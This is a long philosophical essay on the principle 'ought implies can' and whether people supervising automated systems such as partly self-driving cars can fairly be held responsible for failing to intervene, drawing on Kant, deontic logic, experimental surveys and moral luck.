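# "Ought implies can" and the human supervision of automated systems: when is it fair to hold a person responsible for intervening?

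## What does "ought implies can" mean for someone supervising a machine?

"Ought implies can" is the principle in moral philosophy that a person has an obligation to do something only if she is able to do it. Philosophers usually credit it to Immanuel Kant and have long used it in arguments about free will, moral dilemmas and excuses. More recently it has become relevant to the supervision of machines. Cars, aircraft, hospital software and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) now do work that people used to do, and a person often stays on to watch and step in when the machine fails. If she doesn't and somebody gets hurt, it matters a good deal whether she could have stepped in.

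Suppose a woman spends three hours on a motorway behind the wheel of a car that steers, keeps its distance and brakes by itself. According to the manual, she must watch the road and brake if the car makes a mistake. SAE, an engineering standards body, calls this "Level 2" automation, in which the car controls its own steering and speed but the driver must still spot hazards and respond to them. For two hours and fifty minutes the car drives well and she has nothing to do. Then it fails to slow for a van that has stopped in its lane. She has not touched her phone and is more or less looking ahead, but she brakes a second too late. Did she fail to do something she ought to have done?

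### The maxim and its logical form

Most people use the maxim without having heard of it. In *Ought Implies Can or Could Have*, Bassford imagines a man called Ray whom a burglar has tied to a chair. A friend passing the window tells Ray that he ought to call the police, and Ray replies that he can't, because he is tied to the chair. His reply seems a good one, and on the natural reading he is denying that he has the duty. He is using the maxim's contrapositive, the equivalent claim that a person who can't do something has no duty to do it.

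Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, puts this in one line:

O p → ◇p

Here "O p" means "it is obligatory that p" and "◇p" means "it is possible that p". The contrapositive is ¬◇p → ¬O p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* calls the formula "Kant's Law" and also gives a weaker rule, that nothing logically impossible is obligatory. Under the weaker rule, Romeo has no obligation to square the circle, even if he promised Juliet that he would. This rule is hard to deny, but it doesn't release the driver from an obligation to brake a second sooner, since doing so is logically possible.

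Even the stronger formula is too coarse for her case, because the diamond doesn't specify who must be able to act, or when. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends a more specific version, on which a person is obligated at a given time to do only what she has both the ability and the opportunity to do at that time. Ability means the skill, knowledge and physical capacity for an act, and opportunity means being in a situation that lets her use them. The driver has a working foot and has braked thousands of times, so she does not obviously lack ability in the everyday sense. Whether she had the opportunity depends on how long the van was in view. It also depends on whether a mind dulled by three hours of watching counts as part of her or part of her situation, which is harder to settle.

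"Ought" is also ambiguous. Gardner (2013), in *Reasons and Abilities*, points out that the maxim could be about duties or about reasons of any kind (if I am unable to help people in need, I may have no duty to help but still have a reason to), and that people easily confuse it with a claim about blame. That weaker claim, "blame implies can", holds that a person deserves blame for not doing something only if she was able to do it. Stern (2004), in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?*, argues that the most plausible argument for the maxim, that it is wrong to blame people for what they cannot control, supports only the weaker claim, because we can judge a person blameless and still judge that what she did was wrong. Gardner similarly argues that someone who pleads inability as an excuse has already conceded that she ought to have acted, in the sense that all the reasons favored acting.

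So the driver has two different defences. She can argue that by the time the van appeared she no longer had a duty to brake in time, or she can admit that she failed in her duty but deny that she deserves blame.

### What Kant wrote

Kant invokes the maxim in several places but, as Stern notes, never argues for it. In *Religion Within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* he writes that "duty commands nothing but what we can do". In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he cites a Latin tag, *ultra posse nemo obligatur*, meaning that nobody has obligations beyond his powers. The idea is probably older than Kant. Bassford suggests that it may go back to Roman law.

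In the best-known passage, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant unexpectedly reasons from duty to ability. He imagines a man whose ruler orders him, on pain of death, to give false testimony. The man may not dare to predict that he would refuse. But Kant thinks he must admit that he could, and that he knows this because he knows he ought to.

Stern concludes from passages like this that Kant argued from what we ought to do to what we can do, whereas people who invoke the maxim today mostly argue from the limits of what we can do to the limits of what we ought to do. Gardner reads Kant the same way. Sargentis (2022), in *Obligation, Ability and the Deduction of Freedom*, goes further and treats "you can because you ought" as a separate principle that describes Kant's position better than "ought implies can" does. Kahn, in *Some Contemporary Issues about Ought Implies Can*, disagrees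 with Stern and cites passages in which Kant reasons in the modern direction. Kant writes in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that nobody can love at will, and therefore "a duty to love is an absurdity". Stern can partly accommodate this example, since he grants that for Kant nobody has an obligation she is unable to meet, but he denies that Kant let human limits settle what is right in itself. For someone supervising a machine, obligation is what matters, so this dispute probably makes little difference to her.

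A second dispute, about which kind of ability Kant had in mind, matters more for the supervisor. According to Kahn, Christine Korsgaard takes Kant to mean only that we can be motivated to do our duty, while Barbara Herman and Markus Kohl take him to mean that we have a general capacity for the kind of act in question. Kahn himself holds that the person must be able to perform the particular act on the particular occasion. He uses Kohl's example of Meg, who can run perfectly well but gets a cramp after she sets off to pull a child out of the road. Kahn argues that if a general capacity is enough, Meg still has a duty to rescue the child after she gets the cramp, and she has failed in it. On his own reading, the cramp cancels her duty to rescue the child but leaves her with a duty to try.

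If we put the driver in Meg's place, she had the general capacity to brake all along but perhaps lacked the capacity to brake in that second. Kant's text doesn't settle her case, because his examples are mostly about temptation and fear, which he believed a person can always overcome, and wandering attention is neither. Still, a manufacturer who writes that the driver must stay alert at all times, and assumes that she can, is reasoning from "ought" to "can" as Kant did, about an ability that psychologists can measure.

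### Four meanings of "responsible"

Saying that the driver is responsible for the crash might mean that she had a duty to prevent it, that she deserves blame for it, that she owes other people an explanation, or that the law can make her pay or punish her. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar scheme, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. It also distinguishes these meanings from merely being a cause of the crash, which she was, if only because she didn't brake. Her inability to prevent the crash would matter in a different way for each meaning.

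The maxim applies most directly to moral duties. But employers, manufacturers and legislators also assign duties, and a contract term stays in the contract even if nobody can comply with it. Porter and colleagues address this by counting a role as properly assigned only if the person can fulfil it, given her capabilities and the support she gets. Their example of a role that fails this test is taking over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously.

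Under the same framework, a person is to blame only if she could in practice have chosen not to cause the harm, could reasonably have foreseen it, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. A driver who could not have braked in time does not meet the first condition, so she is not to blame. This defence is easier to make than arguing that her duty had lapsed, because it holds whether or not the duty had lapsed.

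A person can owe an explanation without being to blame. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, gives the case of a man who drives into your parked car. You would not blame him straight away, but you would expect him to tell you how it happened, and you could criticise him if he shrugged and walked off. If he maintains his car conscientiously and the steering suddenly failed, he is not to blame. His inability to avoid the collision can be his explanation, but it does not excuse him from giving one. If he never had the car checked, you can accept that he could not have avoided the collision at that moment and still blame him for the neglect. Likewise, the driver on the motorway owes the van's owner at least an account of what she was doing, whether or not she is to blame.

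A person can be legally liable for something they were unable to avoid. Duff mentions the offence of being found drunk in a highway, of which a man is guilty even if police officers carried him there. He thinks this unjust, but courts can convict on that basis. Negligence law comes closer to "ought implies can", because its standard is what a reasonable person would do in the same role. For liability, then, the maxim is mainly a standard for criticising the law rather than a description of what courts do.

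### The supervisor's job

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when its risks call for action. On their account, intervening requires enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to take it. A person who has a stop button but doesn't know when to press it lacks the understanding. The driver lacked the control if the van came into view too late.

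Engineers classify this work by the person's position relative to the machine's cycle of operation, or "loop". A doctor who approves or rejects each treatment a program recommends is in the loop. A person on the loop lets the machine run and steps in when necessary, as the driver does. A person in command decides in advance how the system should operate, for example by allowing an AI agent to read her email but not send any.

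These jobs require different abilities. The doctor knows when to pay attention, because the program stops and waits for her, but she has to understand what she is approving, possibly dozens of times a day. The driver gets no prompt, so she has to notice the mistake herself and then act before the car reaches the van. The owner of the email account can take as much time as she likes, but she has to anticipate how the agent might go wrong.

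Requiring a person to approve every action a machine takes can be one of the loosest forms of control. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish between people who can change what a machine produces and people who can only halt it. In their example, if a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, her role is "trivial monitoring". If it offers several, her choice determines the result, and if she and the planner work out the route together from the start, she shapes it throughout. They still regard the stop-only role as a real safeguard, but one especially exposed to fatigue, to a lack of courage or authority to call a halt, and to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The scheme suits decision software better than cars, because halting a calculation usually leaves things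 as they were, while stopping a car on a motorway is itself dangerous.

### The argument for excusing the supervisor

The maxim and the facts of the job combine into a short argument:

1. A person has a duty to intervene, or deserves blame for not intervening, only if she could have intervened.
2. People who supervise machines often cannot monitor them reliably or act in time.
3. So people who supervise machines often have no such duty and deserve no such blame.

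Many writers hold something close to this. Banks and colleagues, in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, point out that partly automated cars rely on drivers to monitor and intervene, though drivers may be ill-prepared to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn against oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, observes that accidents happen quickly, that intervening can make them worse, and that many people will not hold the driver morally responsible if her negligence didn't cause the accident. That last condition matters because a critic of the driver will reply that she was negligent in letting her attention drift.

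The most direct way to resist the conclusion is to deny that "ought" implies "can". Bradley, in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, thinks the maxim is false in many contexts, and a man who owes ten dollars and has just gambled away his last ten still seems obliged to repay the debt. But rejecting the maxim for duties doesn't refute "blame implies can", and that principle alone is enough to establish the half of the conclusion about blame.

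The claim that people cannot monitor reliably can be challenged on the evidence, such as how fast attention fades, how many seconds a person needs to take over, and how much a good alarm helps. It can also be challenged on its meaning. "Cannot monitor reliably" describes a record over many hours and many drivers, but here we are deciding whether to blame one woman supervising one van. A driver who misses one hazard in five catches the other four, which seems to show that she can spot hazards. The argument is valid only if "can" means the same thing in both premises, and it is not obvious that it does.

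A critic might also accept all of this about the last few seconds but point to what the driver could have done earlier in the day. She chose to switch the system on. She may have felt herself getting drowsy as she passed two service stations, where she could easily have stopped for coffee.

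## Is it true that "ought" implies "can"?

Philosophers who accept the maxim have mostly treated it as obvious, and have put more work into answering counterexamples than into arguing for it. Vranas does both. His argument has three steps:

1. If a person has an obligation to do something, she has a reason to do it.
2. If she has a reason to do something, doing it is one of her potential actions.
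3. If doing something is one of her potential actions, she has both the ability and the opportunity to do it.

Vranas's version of the maxim follows from these steps, and two of them are easy to grant. It would be odd to have a moral obligation to repay a loan but no moral reason to repay it. The third step is true by definition, because he uses "potential action" to mean something the person can do. If someone can't lift a truck with her bare hands, lifting one isn't a potential action of hers, even if she can imagine it.

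The argument therefore depends on the second step. Vranas says it has "an almost tautological ring", since reasons for belief concern things a person might believe and reasons for action should likewise concern things she might do. He also thinks that rejecting it leads to some very strange reasons. For example, a mother whose baby is lying in front of a train would have a reason to run faster than light. Still, he admits that this step may be more controversial than the maxim itself. That is a problem for the argument, because anyone who doubts the maxim will probably doubt the premise too.

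Littlejohn, in *‘Ought’, ‘Can’, and Practical Reasons*, attacks the second step with a story about Jones, who is asked to give alms to the poor but has spent the last of his money on coffee and cigarettes. He does have a pocketknife, so he could kill a passer-by and give away the dead man's money. Littlejohn thinks that Jones has a reason to give to the poor and that this is no reason at all to murder anyone. So Jones has a reason to give without murdering, which he cannot do. Littlejohn's evidence that Jones still has this reason is that he can sensibly regret having nothing to give, whereas he would have nothing to regret if somebody else had already met the need.

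Vranas could answer that Jones is able to give to the poor, if only by using his knife to do something horrible, so his reason does match a potential action. But that reply depends on the knife, and a man with no money and no weapon can also regret having nothing to give. And Littlejohn doesn't have to accept that people can have reasons to outrun light. He suggests a looser rule, that a person can have a reason to do something if she could do it in some circumstances. This rule allows reasons to give to the poor, which people often do, but not reasons to outrun light, which nobody can do in any circumstances.

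Littlejohn objects to an argument for the maxim, not to the maxim itself. If he is right, the driver who braked too late may have had a reason to brake a second sooner, and may well regret that she didn't, but it doesn't follow that she had a duty to. If Vranas is right, his account may help her less than she expects, because on his definition a person can have an ability even if she is psychologically "unable" to use it. A driver whose attention has faded might still be able to brake in that sense.

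### The student who went to the cinema

Many critics think the maxim lets people off too easily. Vranas opens his paper with this objection, presented as a conversation. A student has promised to hand in a paper by nine in the morning, but she went to the cinema the night before because she didn't feel like writing. At 8:57 she asks her professor what she should do, and he tells her to hand in the paper by nine. She replies that she can't, so by the maxim she has no obligation to. The professor complains that anyone could then escape an unwanted obligation by making herself unable to meet it. The student complains that it is absurd to demand the impossible, but he accepts no late work and she fails the course.

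Michael Stocker, who has criticised the maxim since the 1970s, agrees with the professor. He wrote that it would be "at best a bad joke" for someone who has squandered his money to suggest that he no longer ought to repay his debts. On this view, a person still has the duty after becoming unable to fulfil it.

Vranas thinks the duty expires and new duties usually take its place, such as a duty to apologise or to repay the money later. He points out that both sides must accept that the duty expires, since at 9:01 nobody can still be obliged to hand something in by nine. They disagree only about whether it expires at the deadline or earlier, when the person becomes unable to meet it.

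He has two arguments for the earlier time. In the first, you have promised to return a friend's rare book by nine, but yesterday you left it in a distant country. At 8:30 you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which would suit your friend just as well. Clearly you now ought to buy that copy and give it to her. If your original duty still existed, you would have a duty to give her both copies, and you evidently don't. The second argument is about the student. The only relevant difference between 8:59 and 9:01 is that at 8:59 she could still, in some bizarre but possible world, type a whole paper at superhuman speed, and it is hard to believe that her obligations depend on that.

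Neither argument is decisive, and Vranas claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. An opponent could say that you owe your friend the second copy because you still owe her the first, and that giving her either one would meet the obligation.

Another objection is that if the student has no duty at 8:57, we seem to have nothing to blame her for. Vranas replies that we can blame her for going to the cinema and treat the missing paper as a bad consequence of that. He supports this with the case of a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at nine and boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. If she cancels the wedding just after he boards, he is no longer to blame for failing to show up, but he is still to blame for getting on the plane. Vranas also says everyone has to admit that people can shed unwanted obligations, because the student could also get rid of hers by killing the professor.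 But she can't escape the consequences, and he agrees that she deserves to fail.

So for people who have disabled themselves, the two views come to much the same verdict. They differ over whether the student is violating a duty at 8:57 or violated one the night before. (Supervisors sometimes bring about their own inability too, by driving tired for example, and for them it will matter what they did earlier.)

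The views differ more clearly when the person is not at fault. The web page *Counterexamples to ought implies can* quotes Stocker's example of a man who thinks he should clear broken glass from a path where children walk barefoot. Some of the children lasso him and tie him to a tree. Stocker thinks the man could fairly object that the children are keeping him from his duty, which implies that he still has it. The objection sounds natural, but the man might only mean that they are stopping him from doing what would otherwise be his duty.

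Vranas (2024), in *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, describes a case closer to supervision. An accountant is responsible for getting her company's tax return filed by five o'clock, though she may leave the filing to her assistant. At 4:55, as he is about to file it, the network crashes. If the maxim is true, she is no longer obligated to see that the return is filed by five. If Stocker is right, she still is, and she is about to fail to meet that obligation. Either way, it would be unfair to blame her unless she had neglected the network.

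### Does "ought" only suggest "can"?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has a different explanation of why the maxim seems true. In *'Ought' Conversationally Implies 'Can'* (1984), he argues that telling people what they ought to do merely suggests that they can do it. We usually say such things to give advice, and advising someone to do the impossible is pointless, so the listener assumes that we think it possible. But we can also use "ought" to reproach people. If Adam has promised to meet Brown at six but phones at six from a distant cinema, Brown can naturally tell him that he ought to be at their meeting place now, even though Brown knows that he can't be.

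Littlejohn gives some indirect support to this view. In his version of the story about the man tied to a chair, Smith first advises Jones to call the police and then, on learning that he can't, to ask someone for help. Defenders of the maxim take the change of advice to show that Smith's first "ought" was false. But Smith would also change his advice if Jones were merely unwilling to follow it. If he advised Jones to leave his living room unpainted and Jones refused to live with the drab walls, Smith might suggest painting them yellow. Nobody concludes from this that "ought" implies "is willing to", so the change of advice in the first case is weak evidence that "ought" implies "can".

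King, in *'Ought Implies Can'*, objects that we also rely on the maxim when we are not talking to anyone. A woman lying awake and wondering what she ought to do about her sick mother will rule out whatever she can't do, though she has no listener to suggest anything to. King also argues that a mere suggestion should be easy to cancel, as when someone says "some of the guests left, in fact all of them did", but that speakers can't always cancel the "can" in "ought" this way. These are good objections to Sinnott-Armstrong's account, but they don't establish the maxim, which King rejects on other grounds.

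In *'Ought' and Ability* (2011), Peter Graham argues against the maxim by appealing to our judgments about when we may use force against people. Suppose a man is about to kill an innocent person out of a compulsion he can't resist. It seems permissible to use force to stop him. Graham thinks the best explanation is that the man would be acting wrongly, so he ought to refrain even though he can't. A defender of the maxim can answer that the victim's right not to be killed is enough to justify the force, whether or not the attacker is breaking any duty. That explanation seems at least as good, and it fits the fact that we would stop the man without necessarily blaming him.

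Bradley thinks that both sides are partly right because "ought", like "tall", changes its meaning with the context. A man of average height for a basketball player is tall for an ordinary person, and nobody thinks this is a contradiction. Bradley distinguishes three things we might be doing when we say what someone ought to do:

- We might be expressing an ideal. The professor can say that the student ought to hand in her paper even if she has been in a coma for a month. This "ought" does not imply "can".
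- We might be deliberating or giving guidance. At 8:57 it makes no sense to advise the student to hand in a paper she hasn't written. This "ought" does imply "can".
- We might be blaming someone. This "ought" implies "can" unless the person is to blame for being unable, so it applies to the student who went to the cinema and not to the one in the coma.

Bradley argues that the professor and the student disagree about which sense of "ought" to use, rather than merely talking past each other, and that this disagreement matters when one of them is facing a penalty. John Turri, a philosopher who has run several experiments on the maxim, has a similar view. In an abstract reprinted in MindBlog's *How ought exceeds but implies can* (2017), he proposes that we use "ought" both to describe people's responsibilities and to encourage people to fulfil them, and that only the encouragement depends on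 what they can do.

Bradley's account seems the most useful of these for thinking about supervisors. It explains how a manufacturer can truthfully write that the driver ought to watch the road at all times, in the same sense that all teachers ought to explain things clearly, even those who can't. But the manufacturer can't blame a particular driver just because she fell short of that ideal. It must also consider whether she could have met it and, if not, whether that was her own fault.

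### What people say when researchers ask them

Since philosophers disagree about examples like these, some researchers have put them to the public. In 2015, Buckwalter and Turri ran eight online experiments for *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, with American participants, about 40 for each version of a story. In the first, 80 people read about Walter, who has promised to pick up Brown from the airport. On the day, Walter is either in a serious car accident or suffering from clinical depression, and the story states that he is therefore unable to go. Participants chose among four descriptions, which combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". In the accident version, 80% chose "obligated but not able", as did 88% in the depression version.

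They got similar results with other stories. Of 41 people who read about a lifeguard who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, 93% said that she had a duty to rescue both and was unable to. In a story about Michael, whose legs have been paralysed since birth and who sees a girl drowning in a pond, 95% said that he ought to save her and can't. In another experiment, 78% said that a paralysed bystander had a moral obligation to save the girl, but 74% of those asked about legal obligation said that he had none, so participants were not simply ticking "obligated" every time. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that common-sense morality rejects the maxim.

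Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016) found a more complicated pattern in *Blame, Not Ability, Impacts Moral "Ought" Judgments for Impossible Actions*. In their first experiment, Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version his car breaks down on the way, and in the other he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45. Participants rated, from −50 to 50, whether it was "still true" at 11:45 that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. When the car had broken down, 68% disagreed. When Adams had stayed at home on purpose, 60% agreed. In a second experiment with 195 people, judgments about what Adams ought to do correlated positively with judgments about whether he was to blame, but not significantly with judgments about whether he could keep his promise.

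People often cite these two papers together as evidence against the maxim, but their results conflict for cases where a man is unable to act through no fault of his own. Most of Buckwalter and Turri's participants said that such a man was still obligated to act, and most of Chituc and colleagues' participants denied it.

Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does Ought Imply Can?*, suspected that the wording of the answer options explained the earlier result. Someone might choose "obligated but not able" to summarize a story in which a man makes a promise and then has an accident, without thinking that he is still obligated after the accident. They gave Walter's story to 123 people, using three versions of the answer options. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated but not able". When the options read "obligated, even if not able" and "not obligated, because not able", only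 5% chose the first and 88% chose the second. When they kept the original wording but put inability first in each option, the answers split almost evenly.

The researchers also asked a new group of participants what they had meant by their answers. Of 31 people who had chosen "obligated but not able" and agreed that Walter was literally unable to go, 23 said they did not mean that he was still obligated after the accident. In a redesigned experiment with clearer instructions, 126 of 127 participants said that Walter had no obligation because he was unable to go. The word "because" does not seem to have pushed people towards this answer. In a further study of 86 people, about a playground worker whom sudden paralysis prevents from removing broken glass, the proportion who said "not obligated" was about the same with the "because" clause (88%) as without it (84%).

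This is a convincing reply to Buckwalter and Turri, but it deals only with people who are unable to act through no fault of their own. It doesn't explain why 60% of people thought that Adams still ought to keep his promise after deliberately staying at home. Cohen (2017), in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, tries to explain this with a follow-up study by the philosopher Michael Hannon. In Hannon's version, 70% agreed that Adams still ought to meet Brown at noon. But when Hannon offered them more precise options, 58% of those who had agreed said they meant that Adams ought to have met Brown, because he should have left earlier. So at most about three in ten of all participants thought Adams was obligated to do something impossible. Cohen adds that people who want to blame Adams may look for a duty that would justify the blame. Buckwalter and Turri, in turn,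 suspect that philosophers may deny that people had a duty because they want to excuse them.

A larger study bears more directly on drowsy supervisors. In *"Ought Implies Can," Framing Effects, and "Empirical Refutations"*, Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi asked 1,070 people about a passenger who stays seated on a full train when someone with a broken leg gets on. In some versions the passenger is asleep. Participants tended to agree that the sleeper ought to give up the seat, more strongly when the sleeper was "you" than when it was a stranger called Alex. The researchers take this as evidence that people ascribe duties to those who can't fulfil them. Their figures make this doubtful, because the median participant also "somewhat agreed" that the sleeper *can* give up the seat. Each person rated only one of the two statements, so the results don't show how many would have accepted "ought"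 and rejected "can". The results may be better evidence that many people don't regard being asleep as an inability.

Even perfect surveys might not settle whether the maxim is true. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, argue that surveys can settle it, at least if the maxim is supposed to be true by virtue of its concepts. If most competent speakers were willing to say that Pat is a bachelor and not male, we would have strong evidence that "bachelor" doesn't entail "male", and they think the same test applies to "ought" and "can". Cohen replies that conceptual truths, like those proved in logic, can be hard to see, so people may contradict one without noticing. Kissinger-Knox and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion from the surveys, that philosophers can no longer defend the maxim by calling it intuitive.

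Henne and colleagues argue that philosophers who say they are using a special, refined "ought" would need to explain what it means and why anyone else should care about it. This seems right, and it matters for supervision, where the people who assign duties and blame use the ordinary word. But the surveys so far don't refute the maxim even for the ordinary word. When the wording is clear and the person is not at fault, most people agree with it, and when she is at fault they are divided.

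### Blame implies can

We can decide whether it is fair to blame a supervisor without settling this debate, because that depends on "blame implies can", which most of the objections to the maxim don't challenge. Nobody blames Stocker's man for staying tied to the tree. We may use force against Graham's compelled killer, but it would be strange to resent him as we would someone who could have stopped himself. Sinnott-Armstrong told the Duke Chronicle, in *Researchers question Kant’s ‘ought implies can’ principle* (2016), that many people think it unfair to say that someone ought to do what he can't, "but I think that's the way morality is". The charge of unfairness is much more persuasive when someone is blamed for not doing what he couldn't do.

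Surveys support the same conclusion. In their last experiment, Buckwalter and Turri gave 79 people the story of Walter's car accident and asked half of them about obligation and half about blame. Of those asked about obligation, 85% said he was obligated but unable. Of those asked about blame, 97% said he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri call this only an initial test, but Kurthy and colleagues, who disagree with them about obligation, also found very little blame for Walter.

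The principle needs careful wording. Cohen points out that if a person deserves blame now only for what she can do now, then a lifeguard who let a child drown an hour ago deserves blame only if she can still save the child. We can avoid this by using the past tense, so that she deserves blame only if she *was* able to save the child, but then we have to say when. Henne and colleagues think people sometimes deserve blame for failing to do what they can't, because they think Adams deserves it for missing lunch after choosing to stay at home. Bradley makes the same exception. Both are objecting to a version that covers only what the person could do at the last moment. A better version is that a person deserves blame for not doing something only if, at some relevant time, she was able to do it or to keep herself able to do it. Adams could have left at 11:30, so this version doesn't excuse him,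 and it doesn't excuse the student either.

Some philosophers would reject even the claim that blame implies "can". Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for what he did even if he couldn't have done otherwise, for example if someone was secretly ready to force him but never had to, because he did it willingly. Similarly, suppose a supervisor sees that her car isn't slowing for the van and decides, out of spite, not to brake, without knowing that the brakes have failed. She couldn't have prevented the crash, yet she surely deserves blame. A defender of "blame implies can" will say that she deserves it for not trying, since she was able to try, and this seems right. The case also gives no reason to blame a driver who tried to brake but was too late. Other philosophers think that people can deserve blame for things they never chose, such as feeling no gratitude, and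 they might say the same about not noticing a van.

People can accept "blame implies can" and still disagree about who was unable, though, and for most supervisors this is the harder problem. In Buckwalter and Turri's first experiment, all participants agreed that Walter was "literally unable" to get to the airport after a car accident, but only 32% agreed when he had clinical depression, although the story stated that he was psychologically unable to go. Participants also blamed him more when he was depressed, an average of 4.5 on a seven-point scale compared with about 2 after the accident. Buckwalter and Turri attribute this to the stigma of mental illness. A driver whose attention has faded after three hours of watching has no visible injury either, and people who would excuse her for a broken leg may think that she wasn't trying.

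## What does "can" mean when the task is to stay alert?

A driver who has sat for nearly three hours in a partly automated car can look at the road whenever she likes. Her eyes work, nothing blocks her view, and if a passenger said "look!" she would. But hardly anyone can watch the road at every moment for three hours. So whether she "could" have seen the van depends on whether we ask about the moment it appeared or the whole drive, and on how much we require before we say that a person can do something.

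### From physical possibility to fair demands

The weakest sense of "can" is physical possibility. In this sense, the driver could have seen a van in daylight and braked, because the laws of nature allowed it. But this sense is too weak to be much use. *Demanding the Impossible* (Kühler 2015) points out that it would leave someone who can't swim with an obligation to save a child drowning in a lake.

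For Vranas, "can" requires both ability and opportunity, but he defines ability broadly. He sets aside psychological inability and doesn't require success to be likely, so a woman who usually loses to a chess opponent still counts as able to win. She even counts as able to do things that nobody could reasonably expect of her because they would kill her. Vranas chose this definition to get a version of the maxim that he can defend, and he accepts that "can" has other legitimate meanings.

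In this sense of "can", the maxim excuses very few supervisors. It excuses a driver whose brakes have failed, or who comes round a bend and finds the van a few metres ahead, and a nurse whom nobody has taught to read the warning on her screen. It doesn't excuse a driver whose mind has wandered, because she had the skill and a clear view, even though she was unlikely to keep watching for three hours.

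Ishtiyaque Haji, a philosopher who has written several books on obligation and free will, has a stricter version of the maxim: a person ought to do something only if she is physically and psychologically able to do it and doing it isn't strictly out of her control. By this standard, a good swimmer whose phobia makes her incapable of entering the water is unable to save the drowning child.

This seems more promising for the driver, but wandering attention is an unusual kind of inability. The swimmer on the bank wants to go in and can't, whereas the driver would have looked at once if she had thought of it. She couldn't decide to bring her mind back until she noticed that it had wandered. If that counts as a psychological inability, it excuses far too many people. Someone whose mind wanders thirty seconds after setting out in an ordinary car is just as unable, during the lapse, to decide to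 end it.

To treat three hours of watching differently from thirty seconds, we have to ask how reliably people can keep watch and how much reliability it is fair to expect of them. Kühler's reading of "ought implies can" allows for this. He thinks it is a moral principle about fair demands rather than a truth about the meaning of "ought", and he regards strict inability as the extreme case of demanding too much. His examples include a singer with a cold, who can sing but not well enough, and a person whose fear of heights may make it very hard, but not impossible, to climb a ladder and rescue a cat.

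The drawback is that the maxim no longer settles much by itself. Somebody has to argue for what level of reliability is fair to expect in each job, and drivers and manufacturers will probably disagree.

### One moment and a thousand moments

Suppose we divide the three hours into 1,000 moments of about eleven seconds each. At each of them the driver has a 0.999 chance of paying attention, whatever happened at the others. (The figure is only for illustration.) The chance that she gets through the whole drive without a lapse is

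0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

or about 37%, so she will probably lapse at least once. But the van appears at only one of those moments, and the chance that she is paying attention then is 99.9%. Small changes in her attention at each moment make a large difference to her chance of a perfect drive:

| Chance of attending at any one moment | Average number of lapses in 1,000 moments | Chance of no lapse at all |
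|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The calculation assumes that lapses are independent, but real ones probably aren't, because a mind that has wandered tends to keep wandering for a while. If the driver's lapses lasted ten moments each but took up the same share of the drive, there would be a tenth as many of them, and she would have about a 90% chance of driving the whole way without one. She would still have a 99.9% chance of paying attention when the van appeared. But if it appeared near the start of a lapse, she would be much less likely to recover in time.

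Does her duty concern one moment or all of them? An instruction to watch the road at all times seems to mean all of them. Standard deontic logic also pushes us towards this reading, because it lets us combine duties. If a person ought to do p and ought to do q, then she ought to do both:

(O p ∧ O q) → O (p ∧ q)

Applying this rule 999 times combines a thousand duties, each to watch at one moment, into a single duty to watch at every moment. If "can" requires reliable success, the driver can fulfil each separate duty but not the combined one. The maxim then implies that she has no combined duty, while the rule implies that she does. Vranas could say that a 37% chance is good enough for "can", but anyone who requires reliability should probably give up the rule. For example, almost everyone who writes a long book makes a typing error somewhere, but we can still ask a writer to take care over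 every page without thinking that she owes us a book with no errors.

If her duty concerns the moment when the van appears, and she has a 99.9% chance of fulfilling it, she seems able to fulfil it in any sense. So "nobody can watch perfectly for three hours" is a poor excuse for missing the van, since she only had to see one van. But we should expect even an extremely careful supervisor to lapse in about one moment in a thousand, so a single lapse is very weak evidence that she was careless. And if a million drivers like her each meet one van, whoever put them in that position can be confident that about a thousand will miss it, even though each of those drivers could have seen it.

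Her excuse gets stronger as her chance of being alert at the critical moment falls. If that chance was only six in ten because three hours of watching has that effect on most people, a conscientious person in her seat would often have missed the van too. There is no obvious point at which a low chance becomes an inability, which is one reason to treat this as a matter of fairness, as Kühler does.

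### Two drivers with the same lapse

Suppose a man drives the same kind of car along the same motorway an hour later. His mind wanders for exactly as long as hers did, but the lane ahead is empty and he gets home without knowing he had a lapse. We tend to blame the woman more than the man, but we also tend to think that chance can't make one person more blameworthy than another. Philosophers have called this problem "moral luck" since the 1970s, when Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel wrote about such cases.

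If the two are equally blameworthy, we could blame him as severely as we blame her, but then nearly everyone who has ever driven would deserve severe blame too. More plausibly, she deserves as little blame as he does. In experiments Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery published in 2019, most people who compared a lucky and an unlucky person side by side blamed them equally.

There is also a reason to distrust our harsher judgment of her. Amaya points out in *Negligence* that people who know something happened tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand, which is called hindsight bias. Negligence depends on how likely it was given what the person knew at the time. But discounting the outcome doesn't excuse everyone. Amaya discusses a father who leaves his two-year-old daughter standing beside a full bath while he answers the phone, and returns to find that she has drowned. Her getting in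 was bad luck, but he was still negligent, because he should have realised that small children shouldn't be left alone next to a bath. By the same reasoning, a father whose daughter stayed where she was would have been just as negligent. Unlike the fathers, who decided to leave the room, neither driver decided to stop watching.

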